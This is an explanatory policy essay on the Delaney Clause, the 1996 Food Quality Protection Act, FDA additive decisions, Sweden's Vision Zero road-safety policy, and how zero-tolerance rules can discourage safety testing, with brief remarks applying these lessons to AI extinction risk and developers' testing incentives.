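The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and created a single safety standard for residues in raw and processed food. The clause still applies to other food additives, colours and animal drugs, although many newspapers reported that the act had repealed it. In January 2025 the FDA relied on the clause to withdraw approval for a food dye, Red No. 3.

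### Why the deadlock broke

Reform bills had been failing since 1989, when Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a one-in-a-million limit for all food. The Bush administration objected because it wanted the EPA to weigh benefits as well as risks, and wanted to stop states from setting stricter limits. In 1993 Congress considered three more proposals. Two, including one from the Clinton administration, were based only on health risks. The third, backed by farmers and pesticide makers, also took benefits into account. None passed. Bauer blames conflicting interests, the technical difficulty of the subject, and the fact that eight congressional committees and four agencies shared responsibility for pesticides.

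After the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Les v. Reilly*, pesticide makers and farmers could no longer count on the EPA to overlook small risks. In October 1994 the agency settled a related lawsuit by agreeing to a timetable for enforcing the clause. According to *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Turner, 1998), the EPA had 18 months to make final decisions on 35 pesticides with 53 tolerances for processed food, and five years to review studies of about 90 pesticides. It had completed only three revocations by the time Congress acted, so farmers could still lose far more under the timetable than they already had.

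People disagreed about how bad the losses would have been. James Wilson, a risk analyst writing in the magazine Resources in October 1996, thought that strawberries had been about to become "rare, seasonal, and very expensive". Turner considered such warnings exaggerated. For example, manufacturers had persuaded the EPA that typical raisins, which processors wash, contained less mancozeb than fresh grapes, so the clause did not apply to them. He argued that the agency could also have raised the limits for raw crops until they covered the residues in processed food. That would have kept the pesticides legal, but only by permitting more of a carcinogen on fresh food. Bauer adds that the EPA had made its own problem larger by applying the clause whenever processing concentrated a residue, even if the result was still within the limit for the raw crop.

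The 1993 National Research Council report *Pesticides in the Diets of Infants and Children* concluded that children differ from adults in their exposure to pesticides and sometimes in their sensitivity to them, and that existing rules did not protect children adequately. Protecting children from pesticides became a new goal for environmental groups. The Delaney Clause was little help with this because it did not cover nerve damage or birth defects.

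The politics had also changed. Jamie Whitten, a Mississippi congressman who had protected the clause for years from his position on the appropriations committee, left office in January 1995. The new Republican majority then faced reports that industry lobbyists were shaping its environmental bills. Aidala (2026) writes in *Happy 30-Year Anniversary FQPA!* that by the summer of 1996 Speaker Newt Gingrich's office was looking for a "green vote" to counter these reports. Staff for the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the House Commerce Committee already knew the subject from earlier talks on food safety and helped broker a compromise. The committee approved it on 17 July. The House passed it 417 to 0 on 23 July, the Senate agreed the next day without debate, and President Clinton signed it on 3 August.

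Each side got something it had wanted for years. Environmental groups got a health-based standard for all food, extra protection for children, and a deadline for reviewing old pesticides. Al Meyerhoff of the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had brought the case against the EPA, said, "We had a big hammer with Delaney, now we have a new one." Farmers and pesticide makers were freed from the clause, and states largely lost the power to set stricter limits than the EPA's.

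### One standard for all food

Congress changed the definition of "food additive" to exclude pesticide residues. The EPA may now set a tolerance for a pesticide in raw or processed food only if there is a "reasonable certainty" that no harm will result from people's total exposure to it. The FDA already applied this test to additives in general.

The Act does not define this certainty with a number, but the House Commerce Committee described in its report what it expected the EPA to do. For a carcinogen with no known threshold, the added lifetime risk should be no more than one in a million. For an effect that does have a threshold, the EPA should take the highest dose that had no observable effect in animals and divide it by 100. The Act itself adds another factor of ten to protect children, unless reliable data show that a different margin would be safe.

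Suppose an insecticide has no observable effect on rats at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 1,000 gives a limit of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram, or 0.15 milligrams a day for a 15-kilogram toddler. If the toddler takes in 0.10 milligrams from food, 0.03 from drinking water and 0.04 from a treated lawn, the total of 0.17 exceeds the limit, so the residue on food is unacceptable even though each source alone would have passed. The EPA must also count exposure to any other pesticide that harms the body in the same way.

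The EPA can now weigh a pesticide's benefits only under a narrow exception. It may keep an existing tolerance that fails the standard if losing the pesticide would expose consumers to a greater health risk or seriously disrupt domestic food production. The exception covers only effects without a threshold, such as some cancers, and the residue must still be safe for children. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, the risk may be up to ten times the safe level in any one year but only twice the safe level over a lifetime. If the safe level is one in a million over 70 years, a pesticide at the yearly maximum would reach the lifetime limit in 14 years. The exception thus serves mainly to phase products out slowly, and EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* mentions phase-out periods when explaining the lifetime limit. Unlike the Delaney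 Clause, the exception lets the agency consider what farmers would use instead, but it does not apply to new tolerances.

Congress also gave the EPA ten years to review all 9,721 existing tolerances, including 2,008 for carcinogens, against the new standard. EPA's *Tolerance Reassessment* reports that the agency finished more than 99% on time and the last 84 by September 2007. An earlier programme to re-register old pesticides had covered only about 30% of their active ingredients by September 1995, two years before its deadline. The tolerance review figures don't measure reductions in risk, because the EPA could complete a review by leaving a tolerance unchanged, lowering it, raising it or revoking it.

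### Looser for some residues, stricter for many more

| Pesticide residue | Before 1996 | Since 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinogen in processed food, above the raw-crop limit | Forbidden at any level | Allowed up to a risk of about one in a million |
| Carcinogen on a raw crop | Allowed if the benefits outweighed the risk | Allowed up to a risk of about one in a million |
| Other toxic residue on a raw crop | Allowed if the benefits outweighed the risk | Must be safe, whatever the benefits |
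| Other toxic residue in processed food, above the raw-crop limit | Had to be safe | Must be safe, counting other sources and similar pesticides |

The one-in-a-million figures assume that the carcinogen has no threshold and that the EPA does not use the exception for benefits.

The change loosened the limit only for the residues in the top row. It tightened the limit for carcinogens on raw crops, which the National Research Council's 1987 study had found to be a much larger source of estimated risk. The Act was also stricter in one respect than the study's crop-by-crop limit, because it required the EPA to add up a pesticide's residues on all foods.

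Some campaigners still saw the change as a defeat. The National Coalition Against the Misuse of Pesticides accused Congress of "legalizing levels of pesticides that cause cancer". Food and Water, a Vermont group, objected that the 35 pesticides in the settlement could now stay in use, and argued that "No Cancer" was a better rallying cry than "A Little Bit of Cancer". The Congressional Research Service replied that such small risks had been legal on raw food all along. That is a good answer to the charge that the Act weakened protection overall, but the campaigners were right that some residues due for a ban would now face a more lenient standard.

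Industry had the opposite complaint. Weinstein, Holmstead and colleagues (1998), who included the general counsel of the pesticide makers' association, wrote in *The Food Quality Protection Act* that Congress had solved a problem for a limited number of pesticides and created new ones for nearly all the rest. They objected in particular to the cautious assumptions the EPA used when it lacked data. The agency's initial estimates of pesticide concentrations in drinking water were based on a hypothetical farm pond, and they said these could be many orders of magnitude too high.

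Adding up the risks from similar pesticides was even harder. In February 1998 EPA staff appeared to favour a proposal to revoke every tolerance for organophosphates, a large family of insecticides, and then restore those that fit within a safe total. Farmers, manufacturers and food companies protested, and Vice President Al Gore told the agency to work with the Department of Agriculture. Congress had replaced the zero standard with a limit meant to be workable, but a strict limit on a whole class of products that farmers relied on caused much the same political trouble.

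Both sides attacked the children's factor. Wilson called its scientific basis weak, because few substances seemed so much more dangerous to infants than to adults that they needed it. Several states complained that the EPA was not using it enough, and petitioned the agency to apply it to five pesticides. In August 2006 the agency rejected the petition for three of them and postponed a decision on the other two (EPA 2006). Because the Act lets the agency choose another margin if reliable data support it, officials have to make the kind of judgement about safe doses that Delaney had not wanted them to make.

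### What the clause still covers

In 1996 Congress changed only the definition of a food additive and left all three versions of the Delaney Clause unchanged. Turner found that the Washington Post, the Chicago Tribune and the Los Angeles Times had wrongly reported the clause's repeal. A separate bill that year, which never came to a vote in committee, would have replaced the bans on carcinogenic food additives, colours and feed additives with a negligible-risk standard.

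The clause therefore covers what it did before, except for pesticide residues. It still exempts substances that experts generally recognise as safe and carcinogens that occur naturally in food.

These exclusions mattered in 2018, when the FDA withdrew approval for six synthetic flavourings. Environmental and consumer groups had petitioned for the withdrawal, citing government studies in which the flavourings caused tumours in rats or mice. They later sued to make the agency act, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Removes Clearance for 7 Synthetic Flavoring Substances* (2018). The FDA concluded in *Food Additive Regulations; Synthetic Flavoring Agents and Adjuvants* (2018) that all six were safe in the amounts people ate, but that the Delaney Clause required it to withdraw approval anyway.

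Ethyl acrylate shows why the agency was confident. Researchers put large doses directly into the stomachs of rats and mice, which developed tumours only in the forestomach, a pouch that stores food. Humans have no forestomach, and the lowest dose was more than a million times what people got from ethyl acrylate as a flavouring.

The case of methyl eugenol was less clear. The body can turn it into a substance that binds to DNA, and researchers have found the resulting damage in human lung and liver tissue. The FDA usually assumes that carcinogens which act on DNA directly have no safe dose. But it judged the risk from the flavouring to be low, partly because the body produces the harmful substance mainly at high doses. It also noted that people get about 488 times as much methyl eugenol from basil and other foods that naturally contain it as from the synthetic flavouring. By that estimate,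 removing the synthetic version reduces total exposure by about 0.2%.

All six flavourings have natural counterparts in foods such as grapes, pineapple, citrus fruit, peppermint and coffee. FDA (2018) confirmed that the decision did not affect those foods or flavourings extracted from them. A company that could no longer add synthetic myrcene could therefore use myrcene extracted from a plant, which is the same molecule and would carry the same risk at the same dose.

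### Red No. 3

Under the Delaney Clause, the FDA refused to approve the cherry-red dye Red No. 3 for cosmetics because it had caused cancer in rats (*Color Additives; Denial of Petition for Listing of FD&C Red No. 3*, 1990). Manufacturers could no longer use the dye in lipstick, but it was also used in sweets, cakes and some medicines, and it stayed in food for another 35 years.

This happened because the two uses had different legal statuses. FDA's *FD&C Red No. 3* explains that by 1969 the agency had permanently approved the dye for food and medicines taken by mouth, but only provisionally for cosmetics. The FDA could therefore end the dye's use in cosmetics by refusing permanent approval, but to remove it from food, the agency had to revoke a permanent approval. It announced in 1992 that it would do this, then decided that the work would take too many resources.

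The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, rejects this as an excuse. CSPI's *Red 3* says the FDA promised in 1990 to take the dye out of food as well. The group petitioned the agency in 2022 and regards the delay as a failure to meet a legal obligation. Its legal argument is strong, since the clause makes no exception for colours approved before the FDA learned that they caused cancer. But the clause sets no deadline for withdrawing an old approval. The FDA had no discretion over whether the dye was legally safe, but in practice it could choose when to act, and it saw little danger to the public in waiting.

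The FDA finally revoked the dye's approval on 15 January 2025, and FDA (2025) described the decision as made "as a matter of law". At high doses, the dye causes cancer in male rats by raising their levels of TSH, a hormone that stimulates the thyroid gland. The agency said that the dye does not cause cancer in humans this way, that studies in people and other animals had not shown the effect, and that the evidence did not support claims that the dye put people at risk. IACM, the colour manufacturers' trade association, quotes the FDA's conclusion that the dye meets the ordinary standard of "a reasonable certainty of no harm". Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using it, and drug manufacturers until 18 January 2028.

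In 1973, the FDA accepted a similar argument for selenium and ruled that the clause did not apply. By 2018 it had adopted a stricter reading, under which the clause applies even if the cause of an animal's cancer reveals little or nothing about the risk to people. A negligible-risk standard would have let the FDA keep the dye, if its explanation of the rats' cancer is correct. However, the loss to consumers is small if manufacturers can easily switch to an equally safe colour.

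### Petitions and reviews in 2026

Much of the FDA's recent work on additives does not involve the clause. In the summer of 2026 the agency revoked its approval of Orange B and proposed to do the same for Citrus Red No. 2, a dye for orange skins, because industry no longer used either dye (FDA, 2026). In February it had also begun to reassess BHA, a common preservative. According to *FDA Targets Food Chemicals*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the agency will consider whether BHA is still safe under its current conditions of use. The FDA can answer that general safety question without invoking the clause.

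Two petitions that do rest on the clause concern solvents. In November 2023 the Environmental Defense Fund (2023) and other groups asked the FDA to end the use of benzene, ethylene dichloride, methylene chloride and trichloroethylene in making food. The agency had decided in 1985 to keep allowing methylene chloride in decaffeinated coffee. In March 2026 Senator Booker (2026) was still urging the FDA to grant the petition.

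The other petition, which FDA (2024) opened for comment in January 2024, would stop manufacturers from using three of these solvents to make food colours. It was also undecided in mid-2026. PolicyRisk's *FDA Reconsiders Allowing Toxic Solvents in Your Food Colors* (2026) reports that the agency reopened the comment period from 28 May to 29 June.

By then the colour manufacturers had asked for the same change. FDA's *Filing of Color Additive Petition from the International Association of Color Manufacturers* (2026) announced their request, and PolicyRisk's *FDA Eyes Banning Forgotten Solvents in Color Additives Petition* (2026) reports that it is based on the industry having stopped using the solvents. In 2018 the FDA withdrew its approval of a seventh flavouring, styrene, because the manufacturers said nobody used it any more, and it never ruled on whether styrene caused cancer. The FDA has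 exempted impurities from the Delaney Clause since 1982. If it withdraws approval of the solvents because they are no longer used, it can avoid deciding whether the traces they leave in a colour count as impurities or fall under the clause.

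## Vision Zero and zero as a goal, 1997 to 2026

In October 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a road-safety policy whose long-term goal is that nobody is killed or seriously injured in traffic. Annual road deaths in Sweden have since fallen by more than 60%, though 203 people died in 2025. Unlike the Delaney Clause, the policy lets a harmful activity continue while the country works towards zero.

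### What parliament adopted

Claes Tingvall, then the Swedish road administration's safety director, was the policy's main architect. *Vision Zero* (Tingvall and Haworth, 1999) presents the policy as an ethical position that safety cannot be traded for mobility. *This is Vision Zero*, a statement by the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket), compares roads with workplaces, railways, shipping and aviation, where people already take it for granted that accidents should kill nobody.

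Before 1997, road-safety officials mostly blamed drivers. Investigators attributed up to 95% of crashes to road users, so governments relied on education and policing. But most crashes have several causes. A drunk driver hits an oncoming car because he chose to drive, his car didn't test his breath before starting, and the road had no median barrier. Vision Zero's supporters look for the cause that is easiest to change, which is usually the car or the road.

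The policy therefore gives the main responsibility to "system designers", meaning the authorities that build roads and the companies that make vehicles. Road users must still obey the rules, but if they don't, the designers have to take further measures. In *Målanalys och scenarier för 2030*, Sternlund states the principle as a requirement that a mistake should not lead to death or serious injury. The designers' responsibility is largely moral. The Swedish government declined to give them a general legal duty, although an EU directive covers the main international routes.

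The goal is also narrower than its name suggests, since it excludes minor injuries and damaged cars. Swedish planners have replaced many junctions with roundabouts, which tend to have more crashes than traffic lights but far fewer deaths, because cars move through them slowly.

### From the human body to the speed limit

Tingvall and Haworth treat injury as a response to a dose of mechanical force. Regulators presume that carcinogens have no safe dose, but the body can absorb a certain amount of force without serious injury. If engineers keep every crash below that threshold, nobody has to prevent all crashes. For well-designed cars whose occupants wear seat belts, the paper proposes these maximum speeds:

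| Possible collision | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| Two cars, from the side | 50 km/h |
| Two cars, head-on | 70 km/h |
| None of these | 100 km/h or more |

A small difference in speed can determine whether a car hits a pedestrian. Suppose a child steps into the road 13.5 metres ahead of a car, and the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 30 km/h the car travels 8.3 metres before the driver brakes and another 5 metres while braking, so it stops just short of the child. At 50 km/h it would travel 13.9 metres in the first second, so it hits the child before the driver brakes. It also has 2.8 times as much kinetic energy as at 30 km/h, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

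Engineers can lower the speed or remove the type of collision that makes high speed dangerous. Swedish municipalities gained the power to set limits of 30 km/h in built-up areas. On faster roads, the administration began in 1998 to build "2+1" roads, which have three lanes and a barrier between the two directions. The middle lane switches direction every few kilometres so that drivers can overtake. These roads have about 80% fewer deaths. Some of that may be luck, because the first one replaced a road with an unusually bad record, but a fall that large is probably mostly due to the barrier.

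Earlier engineers had tried to prevent crashes by making roads wider and straighter, which encouraged people to drive faster. Vehicle design also helps. In a study of 3,000 Swedish drivers, 82% wore a seat belt in cars with no reminder, compared with 99% in cars with one.

### Results in Sweden

Because the goal has no deadline, Swedish governments have added interim targets.

| Year | Road deaths | Interim target |
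|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 541 | None yet |
| 2003 | 519 (preliminary) | At most 270 by 2007 |
| 2007 | 471 | Missed |
| 2020 | 204 | At most 220, met |
| 2025 | 203 | At most 133 by 2030 |

The Swedish government set its first target in 1998, which was to halve road deaths from their 1996 level. Trafikverket's *En samlad redovisning av trafiksäkerhetsarbetet* called the pace unsatisfactory after the 2003 figures came in, and *A new Objective for Road Safety in Sweden* (Sørensen, Elvik and colleagues, 2007) confirms that the country missed the target. In response, the Swedish Road Administration's *Management by objectives* (2008) proposed new targets for 2020 and closer cooperation with the other organisations involved. Sweden met the 2020 target for deaths, but that was the first year of the pandemic, and in 2019 it had missed the same figure by one death.

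Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), the official statistics, reports that Sweden had fewer road deaths in 2025 than in any year since the Second World War. Deaths per inhabitant have fallen by 71% since 2000. The target for 2030 is half the average number of deaths for 2017 to 2019, according to Trafikanalys' *Uppföljning av de transportpolitiska målen 2026* (2026). Deaths fell by 5% in 2025 and would have to fall by about 8% a year after that to meet the target.

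The comparison with 1997 slightly overstates the fall in road deaths, because Sweden has systematically excluded suicides from the count since 2010. Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025) lists 213 road deaths in 2024 and, separately, 21 suicides in traffic. Including the suicides would reduce the fall since 1997 from 61% to 57%, so the change in definition explains only a small part of the fall.

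Vision Zero's contribution to the fall is harder to determine. One of the steepest declines came before the policy. Trafikverket reports that annual deaths dropped from 762 to 551 between mid-1993 and mid-1994, after a rise in petrol prices and a small fall in traffic. In the six years after parliament adopted the policy, deaths fell by only about 4%. That doesn't show that the policy failed, because rebuilding roads takes years. Over a longer period, though, cars and emergency medicine would have improved even without it.

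Fridstrøm and Tegner (1999), in *A prospective statistical model to monitor the impact of the «Vision Zero»*, pointed out that Swedish municipalities would rebuild roads and lower speed limits at different times. Researchers could therefore separate the policy's effect from national trends by comparing places that had acted with places that had not yet done so. This comparison would measure the effect of the barriers and speed limits, but not of the goal of zero itself, because Sweden might have introduced some of these measures without it.

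The places where people still die fit the engineering theory fairly well. In 2025 most deaths occurred outside built-up areas, and the most common speed limits on the roads where people died were 70 and 80 km/h. Almost half of those killed, including all nine children, were not travelling in a car, lorry or bus.

### Helsinki, Norway and the American cities

Helsinki, a city of almost 700,000 people, had no traffic deaths in the 12 months to July 2025. More than half of its streets have a speed limit of 30 km/h, and the city has also narrowed streets and installed speed cameras. At Finland's national rate, a city of that size would have had about 22 deaths, though this comparison exaggerates the achievement because cities have few fast roads.

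A single year without deaths can also be partly luck. If a city averages three deaths a year and they occur independently, the chance of a year with none is *e*⁻³, or about 5%. The record is good evidence that Helsinki's average is now very low, but not that it has reached zero. MTV Uutiset (2025) reported 177 deaths nationwide by late December 2025, and little improvement in three years.

Norway has had the same goal for nearly as long as Sweden. Its road deaths rose from 87 in 2024 to 111 in 2025, according to preliminary figures in MojaNorwegia's *It hasn't been this bad in years. Tragic accident statistics for 2025* (2026). With numbers this small, chance could account for much of the increase, and it could also account for a year with few deaths.

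In 2014 New York became the first American city to adopt Vision Zero. Its road deaths fell from about 300 in 2013 to about 250 in 2024, a much smaller drop than Sweden's, but the national total was rising at the time. Los Angeles adopted the policy in 2015 and aimed to eliminate road deaths by 2025, but they rose from fewer than 200 in 2015 to more than 300 in 2023. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths nationwide in 2025, or nearly 11 per 100,000 people, compared with 1.9 in Sweden.

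These differences are not a fair test of Vision Zero. Sweden already had some of the world's safest roads in 1997, and American cities do not control vehicle standards or, in many states, their own speed limits. Some cities also used the name for policies closer to the older approach of correcting road users than to the Swedish one of redesigning roads. Critics in New York point out that the police confiscated 923 electric bikes in 2017, mostly from immigrant delivery workers, with little evidence that the bikes were causing serious injuries. The American results still show that a city can adopt the goal without getting the benefits.

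### Whether spending towards zero can cost lives

Rune Elvik of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics made the best-known economic objection to Vision Zero in *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999). He argued that eliminating traffic deaths might take so much money away from controlling other causes of death that overall mortality would rise.

His argument relies on the fact that richer populations tend to live longer. Suppose that every 100 million kronor of lost income leads to one extra death somewhere in society. A barrier that costs 20 million kronor per life saved then saves five lives for each one lost. But planners aiming for zero will eventually run out of cheap measures. If the next one costs 300 million kronor per life saved, it leads to three deaths elsewhere for each death it prevents. In general, a measure saves lives overall only if it costs less per life saved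 than the loss of income that leads to one death.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and his colleagues reply that nobody knows *k* with any confidence. Money spent on barriers is income for the people who build them, so the cost of a safety measure is not the same as a loss to the whole economy. The link between wealth and long life also depends on other things, including how equally a society shares its income.

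This is a strong objection to Elvik's conversion of money into deaths, but his main point doesn't depend on that conversion. If a government can spend 300 million kronor on either a barrier that would save one life or better hospital care that would save ten, choosing the barrier means nine more deaths, whatever the relation between income and mortality. Tingvall accepted a limited version of this reasoning. He thought planners should choose the most cost-effective way to achieve a given road safety benefit, but never exchange a life for some other kind of gain.

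As long as there are safety measures whose benefits exceed their costs, a planner aiming for zero and a planner using cost-benefit analysis can adopt many of the same measures, though they disagree about when to stop adding more. In a separate report on Norway, Elvik (1999) estimated that such measures could prevent about 180 deaths a year, and found that the country could reduce deaths and injuries without spending more on road safety.

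### How an unreachable goal can guide action

Critics also call Vision Zero irrational because Sweden may never achieve it. In 2005, researchers interviewed 20 local politicians responsible for road safety, and most considered the goal important but unrealistic. A few saw no point in a vision that nobody could achieve, while others thought Vision Zero was the only morally acceptable one.

Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero*, defend the goal of zero. They argue that people set a goal because they expect it to help bring about what they want, either by helping them plan and coordinate or by motivating them. A goal should therefore be precise and motivating, and people should be able to measure progress towards it. It also has to be approachable, meaning that people can get closer to it, but they don't need to be able to reach it, as with freedom and justice.

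Vision Zero does well on most of these criteria. It gives a direction (fewer deaths and serious injuries) and an end point (none), but no date, so interim targets have to supply one. Progress is mostly easy to measure, although the goal doesn't specify how to judge a year in which deaths fall but serious injuries rise.

It is less clear that a goal of zero motivates people. Psychologists have found that people generally try harder when a goal is more difficult, if they can reach it and are committed to it. If it is too difficult, they may become frustrated and give up. Hansson and his colleagues found no evidence that Vision Zero has had this effect on road-safety work. In 1993, Elvik found that Norwegian counties with highly ambitious numerical targets improved the most, though counties that cared more about safety may also have set more ambitious targets. His study supports demanding targets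 in general, and Sweden's interim targets might motivate people as well without a goal of zero.

The ethical argument for zero is that setting any other target means accepting some deaths. TØI, the institute where Elvik works, noted in a 2005 report that Norway adopted the goal partly for this reason. Beate Elvebakk, a Norwegian researcher, replied that there may be little difference between trying to reduce serious accidents as much as possible and trying to eliminate them, and that either way "the best one can do is one's best".

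Hansson and his colleagues answer by distinguishing two ways of setting goals. With unemployment, governments usually decide what level is compatible with their other aims and make that level the goal. With murder, they first set the goal at zero, although the police cannot prevent every killing, and treat any later compromise as temporary. Vision Zero moves road deaths from the first approach to the second.

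The distinction matters most when a risk is already small. British safety regulators do not generally require further reductions once a risk is "broadly acceptable", but under Vision Zero a cheap improvement is still worth making. The distinction matters less when a government keeps postponing an expensive improvement, because a compromise that is temporary in principle but has no end date can be hard to tell apart from permanent acceptance.

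Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues write in *The Vision Zero Handbook* (2023) that experience has repeatedly shown that the approach can reduce deaths when governments apply it systematically. Tingvall, the policy's designer, is one of the book's editors, so this judgement is partly his own. Still, it is hard to argue that the goal has done harm, since deaths in Sweden fell considerably while it was in force.

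### Why a missed goal is easier to live with than a ban

The Swedish parliament passed Vision Zero by a large majority, probably in part because nobody had to give anything up immediately. Disagreements grew later, when officials tried to make road designers legally responsible and it became clear who would pay. Congress faced the same conflict as soon as the FDA tried to ban saccharin, and it suspended the ban. A government that misses an aspirational goal of zero can keep the goal and set a new date, so it has less need to create exemptions.

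The disadvantage of Vision Zero is that there are few consequences for missing its targets. Sweden missed its 2007 target by about 200 deaths, and the main result was a new plan. A ban gives a manufacturer a strong reason to replace a product if a safer one exists, but Vision Zero depends on governments continuing to care about the goal and pay for it.

### A harm that can happen only once

Roughly 10,000 people have died on Swedish roads since 1997. Vision Zero could continue despite those failures, and engineers learned from them where to put barriers and which junctions to rebuild, but human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

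Steady progress towards zero is also much less reassuring for such a harm. Swedish road deaths fell by an average of 3.4% a year between 1997 and 2025. If the chance of extinction from some cause were 1% this year and fell at the same rate for ever, the yearly risks would add up to 0.01/0.034, or about 0.29, and the chance that extinction eventually happened would be 1 − *e*^(−0.29), or about 25%. If the risk halved every year instead, that chance would be about 2%.

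One response is to aim for zero smaller accidents and learn from any that happen. This works if small and large accidents have the same causes. Most serious house fires start as small ones, so preventing small fires prevents large ones. But the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had reportedly gone six years without an injury or incident before it exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers. The failures that destroyed it differed in kind from those that cause ordinary workplace accidents. Nobody can yet be sure which smaller AI failures, if any, would give a useful warning of extinction.

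Vision Zero's engineering approach may be easier to apply to AI than its tolerance of failure. Swedish engineers assume that people will make mistakes and limit how much damage a mistake can do. They can do this because crash research has given them a good idea of how much force a body can survive, but AI developers have no comparable measure of how capable a system can be before a mistake with it could be unsurvivable. Without one, a developer aiming for zero extinction risk would still need a separate rule for how much risk to accept in the meantime and when to stop.

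## Why zero-tolerance rules discourage testing

Regulators can enforce a limit on risk only if somebody measures the risk, and the people best placed to measure it are often the ones who would lose most from a bad result. If any bad result leads to a ban, they may prefer not to test. Researchers have found landowners behaving this way under the Endangered Species Act. The evidence is weaker for food companies. For AI developers, the argument is an inference, because no major AI law automatically bans a model when a test finds a dangerous capability.

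### When it pays to test

Suppose a company sells a product worth $100 million to it and thinks a new safety test has a 20% chance of finding a hazard. Knowing the result would be worth $5 million, because the company could fix problems early and avoid lawsuits. The test is optional and, for simplicity, free.

If regulators ban the product after any bad finding, testing brings an expected loss of 0.2 × $100 million, or $20 million, and provides knowledge worth $5 million, so the company doesn't test. If only one bad finding in ten leads to a ban, the expected loss is $2 million, so the company tests. In general, it tests if *K* > *pbV*, where *K* is the value of knowing, *p* the chance of a bad finding, *b* the share of bad findings that lead to a ban and *V* the value of the product. In this example, the company tests as long as fewer than one bad finding in four leads to a ban.

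The stricter rule therefore removes fewer dangerous products, because the company never tests and the product stays on sale with any hazard it has. Under the more lenient rule, there is a 2% chance of a ban and an 18% chance that the company learns of a hazard and can deal with it.

This result assumes that nobody else would discover the hazard. If others would discover it with probability *q*, testing adds less to the risk of a ban, and the expected loss from testing falls to *pbV*(1 − *q*). If *q* is 80%, the loss under the strict rule falls from $20 million to $4 million, which is low enough that the company tests.

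The example also assumes that the product is already on sale. A company that has spent little on a new product loses little by abandoning it, and if the law requires test results before approval, it must test the product anyway. The incentive to avoid testing should be strongest for old, profitable products.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analysed a milder rule, a duty to publish whatever a company learns. In their model, companies without this duty publish good results and hide bad ones. Consumers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether a silent company found bad results or never tested. Under a duty to disclose, companies that test can't hide bad results, so fewer pay for tests, and in an extreme case the duty becomes "self-defeating". Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society.

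Even with compulsory disclosure, companies in this model still have some reason to test, because a good result increases sales. A zero-tolerance rule can discourage testing more. If an untested product sells as freely as one that passed, the company gains little from a good result and loses the whole product after a bad one.

### Landowners, food plants and pesticide makers

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to harm an endangered animal, and under a definition that the Supreme Court upheld in 1995, destroying the animal's habitat can count as harm. The government can permit some incidental harm, so the standard is not purely zero-tolerance, but the Act can still stop a landowner from cutting timber where a rare bird lives. In a 2003 paper, the economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael examined more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina, where the endangered red-cockaded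 woodpecker nests in old pines. The closer a plot was to woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to cut the trees, and the younger the trees were when cut. Owners were apparently cutting early to keep the woodpeckers from settling on their land.

The same year, Amara Brook, Michaela Zint and Raymond De Young published a survey of landowners about Preble's meadow jumping mouse, a threatened species in Colorado and Wyoming. Most had not let biologists check their land for the mouse, or said they would not, because they feared restrictions if the biologists found one. This is closer to refusing a test than cutting trees early is.

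The main food example is *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that made about 1,200 Americans ill in 2025. *FDA's Listeria Prevention Public Meeting* (Henderson, 2026) reports that about 20% of people who become ill die. The FDA allows none of the bacteria in a 25-gram sample of ready-to-eat food. Many other countries allow up to 100 per gram in foods where the bacteria cannot grow, such as frozen foods. An FDA model from 2015 estimated that 99.96% of contaminated servings had 10,000 bacteria or fewer, and that these servings caused about 3.5% of cases. A company that finds a few bacteria may therefore have to recall food that poses very little danger.

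*Alternative approaches to the risk management of Listeria monocytogenes* (Farber, Zwietering and colleagues, 2020) calls the American policy "a very strong disincentive" to test finished food and the surfaces that touch it. This is expert opinion, and the paper does not measure how many tests companies avoid. Two of its eleven authors worked for trade associations, and one of them, the American Frozen Food Institute, set up the expert panel, according to Food Safety News' *Researchers call for change in approach to Listeria in low risk foods* (2020). The institute has other reasons to want a looser rule. In *Creating a Science-Based Policy for Listeria*, it also complains about wasted food and about foreign competitors that face a more lenient standard.

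At an FDA meeting in August 2026, Martin Wiedmann of Cornell University, who also co-wrote the paper, described a small food plant that took about 300 samples a year from its equipment and surroundings and never found Listeria. When researchers took 50 samples there, three were positive. If 6% of possible samples were positive, the chance that 300 random ones would all be clean is 0.94³⁰⁰, or about one in 100 million. The plant was almost certainly sampling different places from the researchers, or sampling them badly. Wiedmann warned that if regulators overreact to positive results, companies "will sample to not find". But this was one plant, and its staff may not have known where to look.

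Zero tolerance for contaminated food doesn't always stop companies from testing, however. Meat plants cannot legally sell food contaminated with *L. monocytogenes* either, yet Stevens (2025), in *Is the meat and poultry industry over-investigating Listeria?*, describes an "unprecedented surge" in their testing.

The evidence that the Delaney Clause discouraged testing is thinner still, partly because companies often had to test anyway. The National Academies explain that pesticide makers had to prove a product was safe before they could register it, and that the EPA could make them prove it again if new data raised doubts. In the National Academies' *Survey of Pesticide R&D Directors*, conducted for the 1987 study of the clause, 20 research directors at major manufacturers considered a pesticide that clearly caused tumours in rats or mice and left residues in processed food. Most thought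 its chance of approval was practically nonexistent under the clause, but at least 50% without it.

Even so, most directors said they would work just as much on discovering new pesticides if Congress replaced the clause with specified limits on risk. But most expected to cut this work if Congress extended the clause to raw crops, and those who gave figures estimated cuts of 35% to 100%. The survey did not ask whether companies avoided cancer tests on old pesticides, and two of the directors' comments suggested that they would need the same studies with or without the clause.

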